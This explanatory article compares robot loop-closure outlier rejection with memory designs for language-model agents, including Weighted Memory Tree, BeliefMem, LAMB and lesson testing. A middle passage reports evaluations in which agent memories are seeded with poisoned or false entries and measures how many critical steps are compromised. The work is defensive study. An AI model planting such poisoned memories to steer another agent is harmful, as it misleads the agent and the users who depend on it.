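*Efficient Graduated Non-Convexity for Pose Graph Optimization* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) refines how fast graduated non-convexity changes the cost. Small steps waste time, while large ones can trap the solver at a wrong map. The method uses the residuals to calculate how far the cost can change before it may develop separate low points, then changes it that far in one step. It took about 60% as long as riSAM, an earlier version that updates the map as the robot drives. Both sorted true from false closures almost perfectly on three data sets with up to 50% false ones. On a fourth, a simulated sphere, riSAM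 at 50% scored 0.999 for precision and 0.985 for recall, where 1 is perfect. The paper shows a run on this data set in which the few remaining false closures ruined riSAM's map.

*Robust Filtering* (2025) repeated Yang and colleagues' comparison on the same two data sets. Graduated non-convexity and a newer method called ASOR beat the other methods, and ASOR generally had the smallest error.

Recent systems tend to combine switching with other checks. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a mapping system for teams of robots that first tests whether new loop closures agree with each other and with the odometry, then applies graduated non-convexity to those that pass. The method by Olivastri and colleagues also starts with a consistency test, then uses switches for periodic clean-ups.

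### Turning down entries in an agent's memory

Some memory systems for language-model agents also lower an entry's influence after storing it. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) arranges an agent's history as a tree, with the user's request at the root, subtasks below it and individual actions at the ends. Every entry has a score between 0 and 1, and a language model receives these scores when selecting entries for the agent's context.

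An action's entry gets a score of 0.75 if the action succeeded and 0.30 if it failed. Each time the model passes over a candidate entry, the system multiplies that entry's score by a factor below 1, and the reduction grows with each consecutive miss. Choosing the entry resets the count of misses, and time alone doesn't change the score.

The system also scores whole branches:

0.6 × (highest score) + 0.3 × (average score) − 0.2 × (share of failed actions) − 0.2 × (share of obsolete entries)

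If a branch scores below 0.1, the system marks it obsolete and leaves it out of the agent's context, but keeps it in storage. If only actions are counted, a branch in which every action failed scores 0.07 and is left out, while a branch with one success and one failure scores 0.51 and stays in the context.

A robot's switch responds to the residual, which measures how far a link disagrees with the rest of the map. Here, two other signals replace it: whether the action worked, and whether the model keeps choosing the entry. The first is only weakly related to whether the entry is true. In an example by Dao and colleagues, an agent looks up who wrote a scientific paper, and an unofficial copy of the page lists a single, invented author. Because the page loaded, the action counts as a success, and the false entry gets 0.75, the same as the entry from the official PDF.

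The second signal can help, because the choosing model may choose the official source over the false entry. If the factor were 0.9, four misses in a row would reduce the false entry's score from 0.75 to 0.26. The system can also mark an entry obsolete when a better one replaces it. But if the agent never opens the PDF, there is no competing entry, and the entry with the invented author keeps its high score. The false link in the badly measured corridor can escape rejection in a similar way, because it pulls the map towards itself until its residual disappears.

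Dao and colleagues tested the system on 100 scenarios whose memories contained 709 sound entries and 409 poisoned ones. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Memory | Critical steps compromised | Poisoned entries still available afterwards | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chronological log | 99.5% | 100% | 18% |
| Tree without scores | 63% | 0.9% | 43% |
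| Tree with scores, but nothing suppressed or condensed | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| Full system | 42% | 0.9% | 58% |

The scores helped, since removing them raised the share of compromised steps from 42% to 63%. But the tree without scores made the poisoned entries unavailable equally well, so the scores were not responsible for that. Even in the full system, two in five critical steps went wrong, although almost none of the poisoned entries remained available afterwards. Most of the harm probably happened before the system set them aside.

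The reported delay was about a tenth of a millisecond or less, far too short for a language model to answer, so the test may be a better measure of the bookkeeping than of an agent's reasoning. In the separate accuracy tests, where the system beat a plain log by about ten percentage points, every question started with an empty tree. Neither result shows how the scores would change over weeks of work.

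Weighted Memory Tree lacks two other parts of the robot's method. When a back end switches off a link, it recomputes every pose that the link had displaced. Weighted Memory Tree hides the obsolete branch but doesn't revise conclusions that the agent has already carried into other branches. It also has no equivalent of the penalty that keeps good loop closures switched on. An entry loses influence when it goes unused, even without any evidence against it, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a useful memory can vanish this way. For example, a note about a yearly tax filing might come up as a candidate many times before anyone needs it.

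The gap between what an entry predicts and what then happens would be a closer match for the residual. Agent 7's note predicted that the Place command would fail to stack blocks reliably, so a few successful attempts would have been strong evidence against it. A back end recomputes its residuals from measurements it already has every time it solves the map, but Agent 7 needed to use Place to get that evidence, and because of the note it threw the blocks instead.

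## Keeping rival explanations alive

A switch variable sets how far to trust one belief, but it doesn't represent competing beliefs. Suppose a scan in the office building with twin wings matches the seventh door of both corridors, and the front end proposes only the link to the east corridor. The back end can lower its trust in that link, but it can't attach the scan to the west corridor instead, because the pose graph doesn't include that option. Similarly, an agent can lower its trust in the note "API X failed", but it can't switch to the explanation that the failure came from a temporary limit if it never stored that possibility.

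### Two models for one loop closure

Olson and Agarwal let a link carry several error models at once. In their *max-mixture*, the density of a measurement *z*, given the map *x*, is

p(*z* | *x*) = maxₖ *w*ₖ N(*μ*ₖ, Σₖ)

Each model *k* is a bell curve N with centre *μ*ₖ, covariance Σₖ and weight *w*ₖ. An ordinary loop closure gets two models. The "true match" model is the front end's link with its stated error. The "false match" model, or *null hypothesis*, has the same centre but an error so large that almost any distance between the two poses is plausible. On each pass, the solver picks the model with the higher density in the current map and improves the map using only that model.

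Bell curves are usually combined by adding them, but the logarithm of a sum doesn't break up into squares, so the fast least-squares solvers no longer work. Taking the maximum instead selects a single bell curve at each point, and the logarithm of that curve is a square plus a constant, which those solvers can handle.

In one experiment, the null hypothesis had a variance ten million times that of the true match and a weight of one in ten million. With those settings in the ten-step corridor, the null hypothesis adds about 48 to the least-squares total, so the solver switches to it once the link is off by seven standard deviations, or 0.7 m. With good odometry, the false link is off by 0.91 m even in the squashed corridor, so the solver switches to the null hypothesis and the end of the corridor returns to 10 m. With bad odometry, keeping the false link adds only 1.1 to the total, so the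 squashed corridor is again the best map. Giving the two models equal weights would not help, because the null hypothesis would still add 16.

On the simulated city grid, ten random false loop closures raised the mean squared error of a standard back end from 0.67 to 525. With max-mixtures, the error was only 0.83 after 4,000 false closures. The back end accepted 51 of them, but these happened to join places that were close together, with an average error of 0.6 m.

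### Models that point to different places

Up to this point the max-mixture does much the same job as a switch, but it can do more when its models have different centres. Olson and Agarwal used this to handle wheels that sometimes slip. One odometry model is centred on the usual motion, with 15% noise, and another, with a low weight, is centred on almost no motion. When they pulled on a robot to make its wheels slip, the back end recovered a much better map than a standard one. It could detect the slipping only because good loop closures contradicted the odometry.

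The weights matter when there is little evidence. Suppose the robot caught on a kerb has a 5% chance of slipping at each of the ten steps. Ten separate slips add 59 to the total, but rejecting the loop closure adds only 48, so the back end rejects a correct closure. With the same measurements, treating the whole episode as one slip would add about 6, and the back end would keep the closure.

A link can also list several candidate places. In another experiment, Olson and Agarwal removed the front end's checks. For every pose in the Intel data, a program compared the laser scan with all earlier scans, without using the robot's position to narrow them down, and put the five best matches into one link along with a null hypothesis. The back end still produced a consistent map, helped by fairly good odometry. In the building with twin wings, such a link could hold the seventh door of each corridor,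 and the back end could switch between them as evidence came in.

Grouping the candidates also saves time. With three candidates per link on the city grid, one round of solving took 0.13 seconds with grouping, compared with 1.2 seconds when each candidate was a separate link with its own null hypothesis and 1.5 seconds with switchable constraints. The solver works with one candidate at a time, so it handles far fewer connections. Grouping also ensures that at most one candidate is treated as right, which separate links do not.

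### What a single map gives up

Engineers kept rival explanations long before this, using *multiple-hypothesis tracking*, in which a system maintains a separate estimate for every combination of explanations. With *N* ambiguous measurements and *c* explanations each, there are up to *c*^*N* combinations. Twenty loop closures with three explanations each give about 3.5 billion maps. The system has to discard most of them, and it may discard one that later evidence would have favoured.

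The max-mixture stores only the 60 explanations and computes one map from them. Storage grows in proportion to the number of links, and an explanation that is not selected now stays in the pose graph and can be selected later. The null hypothesis keeps a very slight pull towards the front end's link, so the link can be restored if new observations support it.

In exchange, the robot gives up any guarantee of finding the best map. Each of the 3.5 billion combinations can still produce its own low point, and the solver finds only one near its starting map. This is probably why max-mixtures rejected every correct closure in the simulated ring, since the solver never tried a map in which all of them held at once. The robot also doesn't learn how close the second-best map came.

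*Discrete-continuous optimisation* treats the choice of explanation as an unknown to solve for. In *Discrete-Continuous Smoothing and Mapping*, Doherty, Lu and colleagues (2022) alternate between labelling each loop closure true or false with the poses held fixed and recomputing the poses with the labels held fixed. With *m* loop closures there are 2^*m* possible sets of labels, but once the poses are fixed, each label can be chosen separately. They prove that neither step increases the error being minimised. The method can still settle on a poor map, as it did on data from an MIT laboratory, where graduated non-convexity did better. With a good starting map, it was accurate and much faster than graduated non-convexity.

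Their software can also report a probability for each label, but the calculation assumes the current map is correct, so it leaves out any uncertainty about which map is right. In the squashed corridor with bad odometry, the weights above would give odds of about 30 billion to one that the false link is true. Starting from the odometry map, the same calculation would rate the link almost certainly false.

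### How BeliefMem stores alternatives

Liao and colleagues brought rival explanations to language-model agents with BeliefMem, published in May 2026. It organises memory by attribute, such as the condition of API X, and stores candidate conclusions side by side, each with a number between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a new observation and extracts candidate conclusions, with a number Δ for how strongly the observation supports each one.
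2. If the attribute is new, the system stores each candidate with its number, raised to at least 0.7 or lowered to at most 0.9.
3. If the observation supports a candidate already in memory, the system raises that candidate's probability *p* to min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99).
4. If the observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the system cuts the old candidate to 0.25 and archives its previous value.
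5. When the agent needs its memory, the system retrieves the most relevant attributes and shows up to four candidates for each, with their probabilities.

The formula in step 3, called *noisy-OR*, treats each observation as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion remains unproven only if every observation fails. A candidate at 0.7 that receives support of 0.5 rises to 0.85, and a second such observation raises it to 0.925. Two copies of one observation would raise it just as much as two different observations. The cap of 0.99 keeps any candidate from becoming certain.

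An attribute's relevance in retrieval falls with the time since its last update, but the probabilities stay the same. Disuse can therefore make a useful belief harder to find but not less credible, whereas in Weighted Memory Tree it lowers the belief's credibility.

### Results on ALFWorld and LoCoMo

In the household simulation ALFWorld, agents with BeliefMem solved 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for agents with ReadAgent, the best competing memory, and 22.4% for agents without memory. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem with GPT-4o-mini scored 42.4 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. Mem0 scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 in its developers' report.

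The lead on ALFWorld depends on how many recorded expert runs the memory holds. The score was 59.9% with 1,500 runs and 58.7% with the full 3,000. With 1,000 or 2,000 runs, it was about 53%, slightly below ReadAgent. The test has 274 tasks, so chance alone could shift a result by about three percentage points.

The researchers also removed parts of the system. Mem0 is in the table for comparison.

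| Memory | ALFWorld tasks solved | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|
| Full BeliefMem | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates, but no probabilities shown | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| No merging of new evidence | 40.8% | 20.4 |
| Only the likeliest candidate kept | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| Mem0 | 39.8% | 35.2 |

On ALFWorld, about three-quarters of the gain over the single-candidate version came from showing the alternatives, even without their probabilities. On LoCoMo, most of the gain came from the probabilities. But the ablation probably exaggerates the value of keeping rivals, because the single-candidate version is a weak stand-in for ordinary memory. It did much worse than Mem0, which also stores single conclusions.

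Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found no such benefit on LoCoMo. Singh's memory system, Nous, keeps a probability for every value of an attribute and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. On 385 LoCoMo questions, a version that kept only the newest value did about as well, scoring 36.3 for word overlap against 36.8 for Nous. LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory evidence of differing quality, so there were few conflicts for the probabilities to help resolve. Listing every value seen mattered more, because some questions ask for all of them. Listing values may also account for part of BeliefMem's advantage.

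Neither benchmark shows whether an agent can get rid of a false belief. In ALFWorld, the researchers built the memory from expert runs before testing began. They therefore ran a separate test on 102 flawed conclusions from BeliefMem's own ALFWorld memory. Each contradicted the best action and was retrieved when the correct conclusion was not. Each memory then received ten updates, drawn at random from five valid and five misleading observations. BeliefMem ended up ranking the correct conclusion above the flawed one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored one conclusion, and it took 4.75 updates on average to do so.

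That is good evidence that stored alternatives make correction easier once evidence arrives. But the researchers supplied the evidence, and about half of it was right. An agent caught in the self-reinforcing loop never calls API X, so it gets no such evidence. The test also scored rankings rather than an agent's later actions.

### One false observation against a true belief

BeliefMem's rule for contradictions can displace a true belief as quickly as a false one. Suppose an agent has seen forty times that the company's backups go to server A, and holds that belief at 0.99. It then misreads one log and concludes that they go to server B. The rule lowers the belief in server A to 0.25 and adds server B at 0.7 or more. The forty observations protect the belief in server A no more than a single one would have.

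Bayes' rule would lower confidence far less abruptly. If each observation is nine times as likely to occur when what it reports is true as when it is false, one contradicting observation cuts the odds that a belief is true from 99:1 to 11:1, which is still a 92% probability.

The next correct observation, with a strength of 0.8, would put server A back on top by raising it to 0.85 and cutting server B to 0.25. But if one observation in ten is wrong, the leading candidate will keep being wrong about a tenth of the time, however long the agent works. Liao and colleagues report better behaviour on 211 LoCoMo questions, where the correct conclusion ranked first more often as evidence accumulated, reaching 88%. A simple count of mentions did worse. The system matches entries by keywords, so it may miss some contradictions and apply the cut less often than the rule suggests.

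The sharp cut does suit facts that change. If the company has moved its backups, forty old observations should not outweigh the new one. Unlike a memory that overwrites, BeliefMem also still shows server A to the agent. An agent that reads "server B, 0.8; server A, 0.25" might check before deleting anything, though it can't tell from the numbers that forty observations once supported server A.

The injection test started from false beliefs, so it didn't measure this risk. A simulation by Singh comes closer to measuring it, because it gives the memory four trusted statements before any false ones. A memory that kept the latest value switched to the false one after a single false statement in every trial. A memory that kept the majority value never switched after one or three false statements, but always did after ten.

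### Why no belief should have probability 1

For a belief *h* and evidence *e*, Bayes' rule is

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*)P(*h*) / [P(*e* | *h*)P(*h*) + P(*e* | not *h*)P(not *h*)]

If P(*h*) is 1, then P(not *h*) is 0 and the second term in the brackets is 0. The fraction is 1 again for any evidence that is possible under *h*. If the evidence is impossible under *h*, the rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A belief with probability 0 stays at 0 for the same reason.

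Enough contrary evidence can overturn a false belief if the agent is less than 100% sure of it. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that API X is down, and a successful call is ten times as likely if API X is working as if it is down. One successful call lowers the belief to 91%, a second to about 50% and a third to 9%. From 99.9999%, it would take six successful calls to reach about 50%, and from 100%, no number of calls would lower the belief.

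A robot's ordinary loop closure is almost as rigid, because its bell curve gives a large error very little probability. Giving even a tiny weight to the null hypothesis that the loop closure is wrong avoids this problem. Olson and Agarwal found that a weight of 10⁻⁵ was enough to prevent radical distortion of the map.

BeliefMem doesn't use Bayes' rule, and its contradiction rule would lower a belief held at probability 1 as readily as one held at 0.99, so its cap mainly keeps the model that reads the memory from treating a conclusion as settled. The cap doesn't make an agent test its beliefs. In the earlier example, calling API X was worthwhile if the chance of success was above one in eleven. An agent that is 99% sure of failure puts the chance of success at 1%, so it doesn't call. If its memory also lists "temporary limit, 0.25", it has a reason to try.

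### Stated confidence is not a calibrated probability

That reasoning assumes that the numbers are *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the beliefs marked 0.8 turn out to be true. Liao and colleagues write that BeliefMem's values are confidence scores, "not calibrated probabilities". Some can't be probabilities, because two conclusions that exclude each other can both enter at 0.7, which adds up to 1.4. A candidate that the model scored at 0.3 also enters at 0.7.

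A small miscalibration can change what an agent does. If an agent marks its belief that API X is broken at 0.99, but beliefs marked 0.99 are true only 85% of the time, the API has a 15% chance of working and the agent should have called it.

Confidence inferred from text may mostly reflect its wording. Singh had a language model rate each statement's reliability from its phrasing. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. False statements written in an authoritative style, with words such as "confirmed" and "verified", scored 0.96.

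These ratings helped when confident speakers were usually right. In 48 invented scenarios of that kind, Nous gave the correct current value every time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. In 12 scenarios where the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, Nous was wrong every time, while keeping the latest value was right in 42%. Singh wrote the first group so that confidence would match truth, so these scenarios don't show how often confident speakers are right in real conversations.

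Keeping all the alternatives may not help much without a useful measure of reliability. In a simpler simulation where every statement counted equally, Bayesian updating found the current value 67% of the time, compared with 74% for keeping the latest value. When each statement came with its true reliability, Bayesian updating was right every time.

### Rival hypotheses inside the model

Storing a separate probability for each belief also omits how the beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink. If a memory gives each place 50% and treats the two as independent, it implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. A memory that stores two complete hypotheses, "cabinet and not sink" and "sink and not cabinet", rules out both impossible cases.

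*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a memory made of whole hypotheses. The system stores them as lists of numbers that the language model reads directly, instead of as text. One shared part is meant to hold what the agent has established, and eight others hold competing hypotheses, each with a weight. After every action, the system compares the outcome with what each hypothesis predicted, uses the differences to update the hypotheses, and then recalculates their weights. This method is closer to a robot's residual than to a confidence score, because it depends on whether a prediction came true.

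The researchers trained LAMB on recorded runs, using the simulator's true state as a guide. They then used it with Qwen3-8B, a small model. The table shows the share of tasks solved for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and average progress for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | LAMB | Best other trained method | Gemini 3 Flash with its full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 92.5% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
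| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 83.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| BabyAI (grid worlds) | 89.6% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| Crafter (survival game) | 58.6% | 39.1% | 50.9% |

The rival hypotheses account for only part of the system's performance. When Ding and colleagues removed them and retrained the system, the share of ALFWorld tasks it solved within 50 actions fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, a difference of ten tasks out of 200. When they replaced the whole structure with the same number of unorganised memory slots, the share fell to 51.5%.

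LAMB also tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, where it solved 6% of tasks, far below the 59.9% its developers reported. The set-ups differed, and LAMB's test allowed 30 actions instead of 50. But the lower limit can't be the main reason for the gap, because even when BeliefMem was allowed 50 actions it used 47.8 on average, so it seldom finished a task. Results for these memories evidently depend a great deal on the agent that uses them.

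LAMB starts over with each task, so it is not yet a long-term memory, and nobody has tested it with planted false beliefs. Such beliefs would also be hard to remove, because LAMB would spread each one over thousands of numbers. Cloos and colleagues could find and delete every mention of Agent 7's belief about stacking blocks because the agent had written it in plain text.

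## Checking whether a belief agrees with the others

Switch variables and max-mixtures test each link by how well it fits the current map, so they can give wrong results when the map is bad. Other methods compare the links with each other and look for the largest *consistent set*, a group of links that can all hold at once within their stated errors.

A back end can calculate whether two loop closures agree, even though it can't observe whether either is true. True closures all describe the same building, so they agree apart from noise. False ones usually come from unrelated mistakes, so they are unlikely to agree with other closures. The largest consistent set therefore probably consists of true closures, even if they are a minority. If ten closures are true and ninety false ones put the robot in ninety different places, the largest consistent set is still the ten true ones.

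The reasoning fails when the false closures agree with each other. Suppose a robot in the building with twin wings makes twenty false closures that all shift its estimated position by the same forty metres, and only fifteen true closures cover that stretch. The largest consistent set then consists of the false closures.

Finding the largest set exactly is also slow, because *n* closures have 2ⁿ possible sets. Five closures have 32, and the 894 in the Intel data have about 10²⁶⁹. Olivastri and colleagues mention an exact method that skips many of these sets, but it is still too slow for a robot that needs its map while driving.

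### Grouping closures by time

RRR, short for "realizing, reversing, recovering", reduces the work by clustering closures that are close together in time. It first checks whether the closures in each cluster agree with each other, then whether the clusters agree. It uses everything that passes both checks in place of the largest consistent set.

Twenty successive false closures in the twin corridor would form one cluster and pass the first check, because they all contain the same error. Only comparing that cluster with others could expose them.

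RRR beat switchable constraints on two of three real recordings in 2013, but it did badly when Olivastri and colleagues added false closures between random poses. On flat maps, it succeeded in 40% of runs with 10% false closures and in none with 50%. A random false closure often has no neighbours in time, so the check within its cluster has few other closures to compare it with. That may explain part of the difference from the 2013 results, though RRR did much better on three-dimensional camera data with the same kind of errors, succeeding in 90% and 63% of runs.

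### Comparing closures in pairs

*Pairwise Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Multi-robot Map Merging* (Mangelson, Dominic and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for teams of robots. When two robots start in different places, no odometry joins their maps. A single closure between the maps only determines how they overlap, so a contradiction is possible only when there are at least two closures.

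Lajoie and colleagues, who use the method in DOOR-SLAM, describe the test as a round trip. The trip crosses from the first robot's path to the second's by one closure, follows the second robot's odometry to the other closure, crosses back, and returns along the first robot's odometry. Without noise, it would end where it began. A chi-square test checks whether the gap between the start and end is small enough to be noise.

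In an invented example, two robots drive down the same corridor, and robot 1 starts ten metres behind robot 2. Robot 1's distance reading at any door should therefore be ten metres higher than robot 2's. The front end proposes five closures, but closure D wrongly matches one door with the next, two metres further on.

| Closure | Robot 1's reading | Robot 2's reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
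| A | 13.1 m | 3 m | 10.1 m |
| B | 15.9 m | 6 m | 9.9 m |
| C | 20.0 m | 10 m | 10.0 m |
| D (false) | 24.0 m | 12 m | 12.0 m |
| E | 70.2 m | 60 m | 10.2 m |

Each closure has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and so does each metre of odometry. For C and D, the differences are 2 m apart. The variance is 0.02 for the two closures plus 0.06 for the six metres of odometry between them, so the test gives 2²/0.08 = 50, far above the limit of 3.84. For D and E, the differences are 1.8 m apart, but the robots drove 94 metres between those closures, which raises the variance to 0.96. The test then gives 1.8²/0.96 ≈ 3.4, which passes.

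In a *compatibility graph*, each closure is a node, and a line joins two closures that pass the test:

```
A ------- B
| \     / |
|   \ /   |
|   / \   |
| /     \ |
C ------- E ------- D
```

A *clique* is a group of nodes in which every node is joined to every other. The largest clique here is A, B, C and E, so the method rejects D. A system that compared D only with E would have kept D.

For the 894 closures in the Intel data, this takes 399,171 pair tests, which a computer can do quickly. Finding the largest clique can still take a very long time in a large graph, so practical systems often use a good approximation.

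The largest clique is not always the best choice, because a line in the graph doesn't show how well two closures agree. *CLIPPER* (2024) scores each pair between 0 and 1 and looks for the densest group. To find a group's density, it adds up each member's scores with the others, plus 1 for itself, and averages these totals. Three closures that barely agree, with scores of 0.2 for each pair, have a density of 1.4. Two that agree perfectly have a density of 2, so the method selects the pair.

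### When every pair agrees but the group does not

A clique guarantees only that its members agree in pairs. Lajoie and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't test the members all together, but write that it typically rejects gross outliers.

A group of closures can fail the test even when every pair in it passes, because small disagreements add up. Suppose ten closures put the difference between two robots' readings at 10 m and ten others put it at 10.27 m, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and negligible odometry error. Any two closures pass, with a value of at most 3.6. But the best compromise, 10.135 m, leaves each closure off by 1.35 standard deviations. The squares of these errors total 36, which exceeds the 95% limit of about 30 for twenty such closures, so the group fails.

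The problem is worse when each measurement alone leaves many possibilities open. Suppose a robot measures five metres to each of two radio beacons that are six metres apart. It must be at one of two points, four metres to either side of the line between the beacons. A third beacon is really six metres away, but its signal bounces off a wall and the robot measures nine. Each measured distance puts the robot on a circle around that beacon. Any two of the circles cross, so every pair of measurements is compatible, but no point lies on all three.

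Forsgren, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *Group-k Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Outlier Detection*, test groups of *k* measurements at a time for consistency. This takes more computation, since 894 measurements form about 119 million groups of three.

The method also has to keep the results as groups. *Optimal and Robust Category-level Perception* (2022) gives an example with four inliers, numbered 1 to 4, and one outlier, numbered 5. The groups 1-2-5, 2-3-5 and 2-4-5 pass by chance. The largest set in which every group of three passes is still 1 to 4. But an earlier method, *ROBIN* (2020), draws an ordinary graph and joins two measurements if they appear together in any group that passed. This joins the outlier to all four inliers, so the largest clique contains all five measurements.

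### TACO

A driving robot has to accept or reject each loop closure soon after the front end proposes it. TACO, which Olivastri and colleagues published in June 2026, approximates the largest consistent set of closures by processing them one at a time. It assumes that odometry contains no outliers and that most loop closures are true.

Its first stage tests each new closure against those already accepted:

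1. It takes the stretch of the robot's path between the two poses that the closure joins. If an accepted closure connects this stretch to an earlier pose, it extends the stretch back to that pose.
2. It computes the best map of the stretch, giving odometry ten times its usual weight.
3. It applies a chi-square test to every link in the stretch, using the ordinary weights, and accepts the closure only if all of them pass.
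4. If it accepts the closure, it moves the later part of the map to match. Otherwise it restores the old poses.

The second stage starts whenever the first has accepted ten more closures. It gives each of the ten a switch variable and solves part of the map again. Odometry and closures that survived an earlier recheck keep this part connected even if all ten switches go to zero. The method then removes any closure whose switch falls below 0.9 and recomputes the map.

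Olivastri and colleagues added random false closures to four 2D data sets and three 3D ones, making ten versions of each at every error rate. They counted a run as successful if the overall position error stayed below 0.75 m. They report success rates above 90% in 2D and 83% in 3D with up to 50% false closures, although their detailed 2D results fall to 87.5% at two of the error rates. An update took about 45 milliseconds on average in 2D and 100 in 3D.

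In 2D, graduated non-convexity was more reliable, at 92.5% to 100%. However, it took 23 seconds per update at the highest error rate. TACO's advantage was much smaller in 3D, where there were only about 60 true closures. Switchable constraints succeeded in at least 93% of runs there and took about 140 milliseconds.

Running the first stage alone shows what rechecking adds. The table gives the share of successful 2D runs.

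| False closures | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 90% | 95% | 70% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| With rechecking | 100% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 90% |

When 50% of closures were false, rechecking raised the number of good maps from 27 to 36 out of 40 and added about a millisecond or less to the average update. It also removed some true closures, lowering the share kept in the final map from around 95% to 90%. This was a good trade because losing a true closure mainly leaves some drift uncorrected, while keeping a false one can distort the whole map.

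Rechecking also makes the method less sensitive to its settings. The first stage worked best with a tenfold odometry weight and did noticeably worse at other low values. With rechecking, success stayed above 80% over a wide range of weights up to 50.

TACO fails more often when the second assumption doesn't hold. In tests on three flat data sets, it succeeded in 80% of runs with 60% false closures and in 53% of runs with 90%. Switchable constraints succeeded in 87% of runs at the highest rate, but each update took more than nine seconds. The added closures were random, as in the tests of graduated non-convexity, so these results don't show how TACO would handle twenty matching mistakes.

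### How one early mistake shuts out the truth

A set built one closure at a time depends on the order in which closures arrive, unlike the largest consistent set. Suppose a system accepts a closure if it agrees with everything accepted so far. If the five closures in the corridor example arrive in alphabetical order, the system rejects D and keeps the other four.

If D arrives first, nothing contradicts it and the system accepts it. A, B and C are true, but each conflicts with D, so the system rejects all three. It accepts E, which leaves one true closure and one false one in the final set. If the closures arrive in random order, this happens a quarter of the time, whenever D comes before A, B and C.

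TACO's first stage has the same weakness. Every link in the stretch has to pass, so a single false closure can block any number of true ones. Olivastri and colleagues write that the risk is highest early, when the system has accepted few closures or none. This is probably also why TACO needs most closures to be true, since the more false closures there are, the more likely one is to arrive before the evidence against it.

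Each wrong rejection also removes evidence that could have exposed the mistake. Three closures contradicted D, and the system kept none of them. A recheck of D and E might not find a conflict, and if it did, it could not show which was wrong. TACO's second stage can remove accepted closures but can't restore rejected ones, and Olivastri and colleagues leave restoring them to future work. A system that kept all five closures and searched them again would find the right four regardless of the order in which they arrived.

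### Testing a lesson before storing it

Checking an agent's notes against each other is less informative than checking loop closures against each other. All closures between two robots' maps measure the same displacement, so their agreement is evidence that they are correct. Two notes can be compatible without either supporting the other, as with "API X failed" and "the user prefers tea". The largest consistent set of an agent's notes would therefore include almost all of them, including false ones.

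A lesson about how to act makes predictions that an agent can test. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) uses this idea in a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. After a task, a language model proposes up to three lessons. Each has four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and which program can check the result. For example, one lesson applies when a user asks for a return flight and gives both dates. The agent should select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching, and a program then inspects the booking database.

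The agent adopts the lesson temporarily, without writing it to memory. The method compares its results with and without the lesson on three sets of tasks:

- Eight tasks where the lesson should help. The average score has to rise by at least three percentage points.
- Sixteen tasks chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad, such as ones that look similar but need a different action. The lesson may fail on at most 5% of them.
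- Sixteen tasks that the agent already solves. The average loss may be at most one percentage point.

One failure in sixteen is 6.25%, so with these settings a single failure in the second set blocks the lesson. The method can then narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it again. For example, one lesson told the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores by 10.4 points but failed on three of the sixteen tasks, some of which asked for a second event or a cancellation. The narrower version, which applied only if there was exactly one matching event and the user wanted to change its time, raised scores by 7.6 points and failed on none of the tasks. The island agent's note that a rock could not be placed also needed narrower conditions.

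In one run, the method stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had helped on their intended tasks. On average, these 101 lessons failed 23% of the tasks designed to expose their flaws, so a system that checked only for improvement would have stored many bad lessons.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the method. A stored lesson counts as harmful if it lowers scores on separate tasks. WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on websites.

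| Version | Harmful stored lessons | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No monitoring after storage | 6.5% | 39.0% |
| No tasks the agent already solves | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| A language model's judgement instead of a checking program | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| No tasks chosen to expose broad lessons | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| Lessons as free text | 11.3% | 35.6% |

The monitoring works somewhat like TACO's second stage. The method records how often a stored lesson fails to produce its expected result, and stops retrieving the lesson if it fails too often. It keeps the lesson and its test results in an archive.

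A lesson that fails in 10% of relevant cases still has a 19% chance of passing all sixteen tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a lesson's failure rate is below 5% would take 59 passes in a row on independent tests. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of their method that allows for this uncertainty, but their default version uses the raw failure rate. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of task that the method generates for its tests.

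Choosing the tests carefully helps. With eight tests per lesson, targeted tasks exposed about twice as many bad lessons as random ones.

The good results typically took 20 to 40 checks per candidate, or roughly 73 to 146 per stored lesson at that run's acceptance rate. Each check requires the agent to attempt a task. The reported experiments, including the comparisons with other methods, used about 555,000 language model calls and 841,000 checks in total. That many checks per lesson may be reasonable for a booking rule that an agent will use thousands of times, but not for a note that it may need once.

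The order in which an agent learns its lessons could still matter, because the method tests each new lesson on an agent that already uses the old ones. Suppose Agent 7 had stored its false belief about the Place command and learned to build towers by throwing blocks. A correct lesson to use Place might at first make the agent fail at some towers it could already build, and the method would reject the lesson for a loss of just over one percentage point. Tang and colleagues didn't test the method on an agent that started with false beliefs.

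### When no test is available

Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution leaves out any task that its checking program can't score reliably. Many memory entries can't be turned into a task that a program can score reliably. For example, no program can run an experiment to find out whether the friends who supported a user were Linda and Mark or Linda and Joseph.

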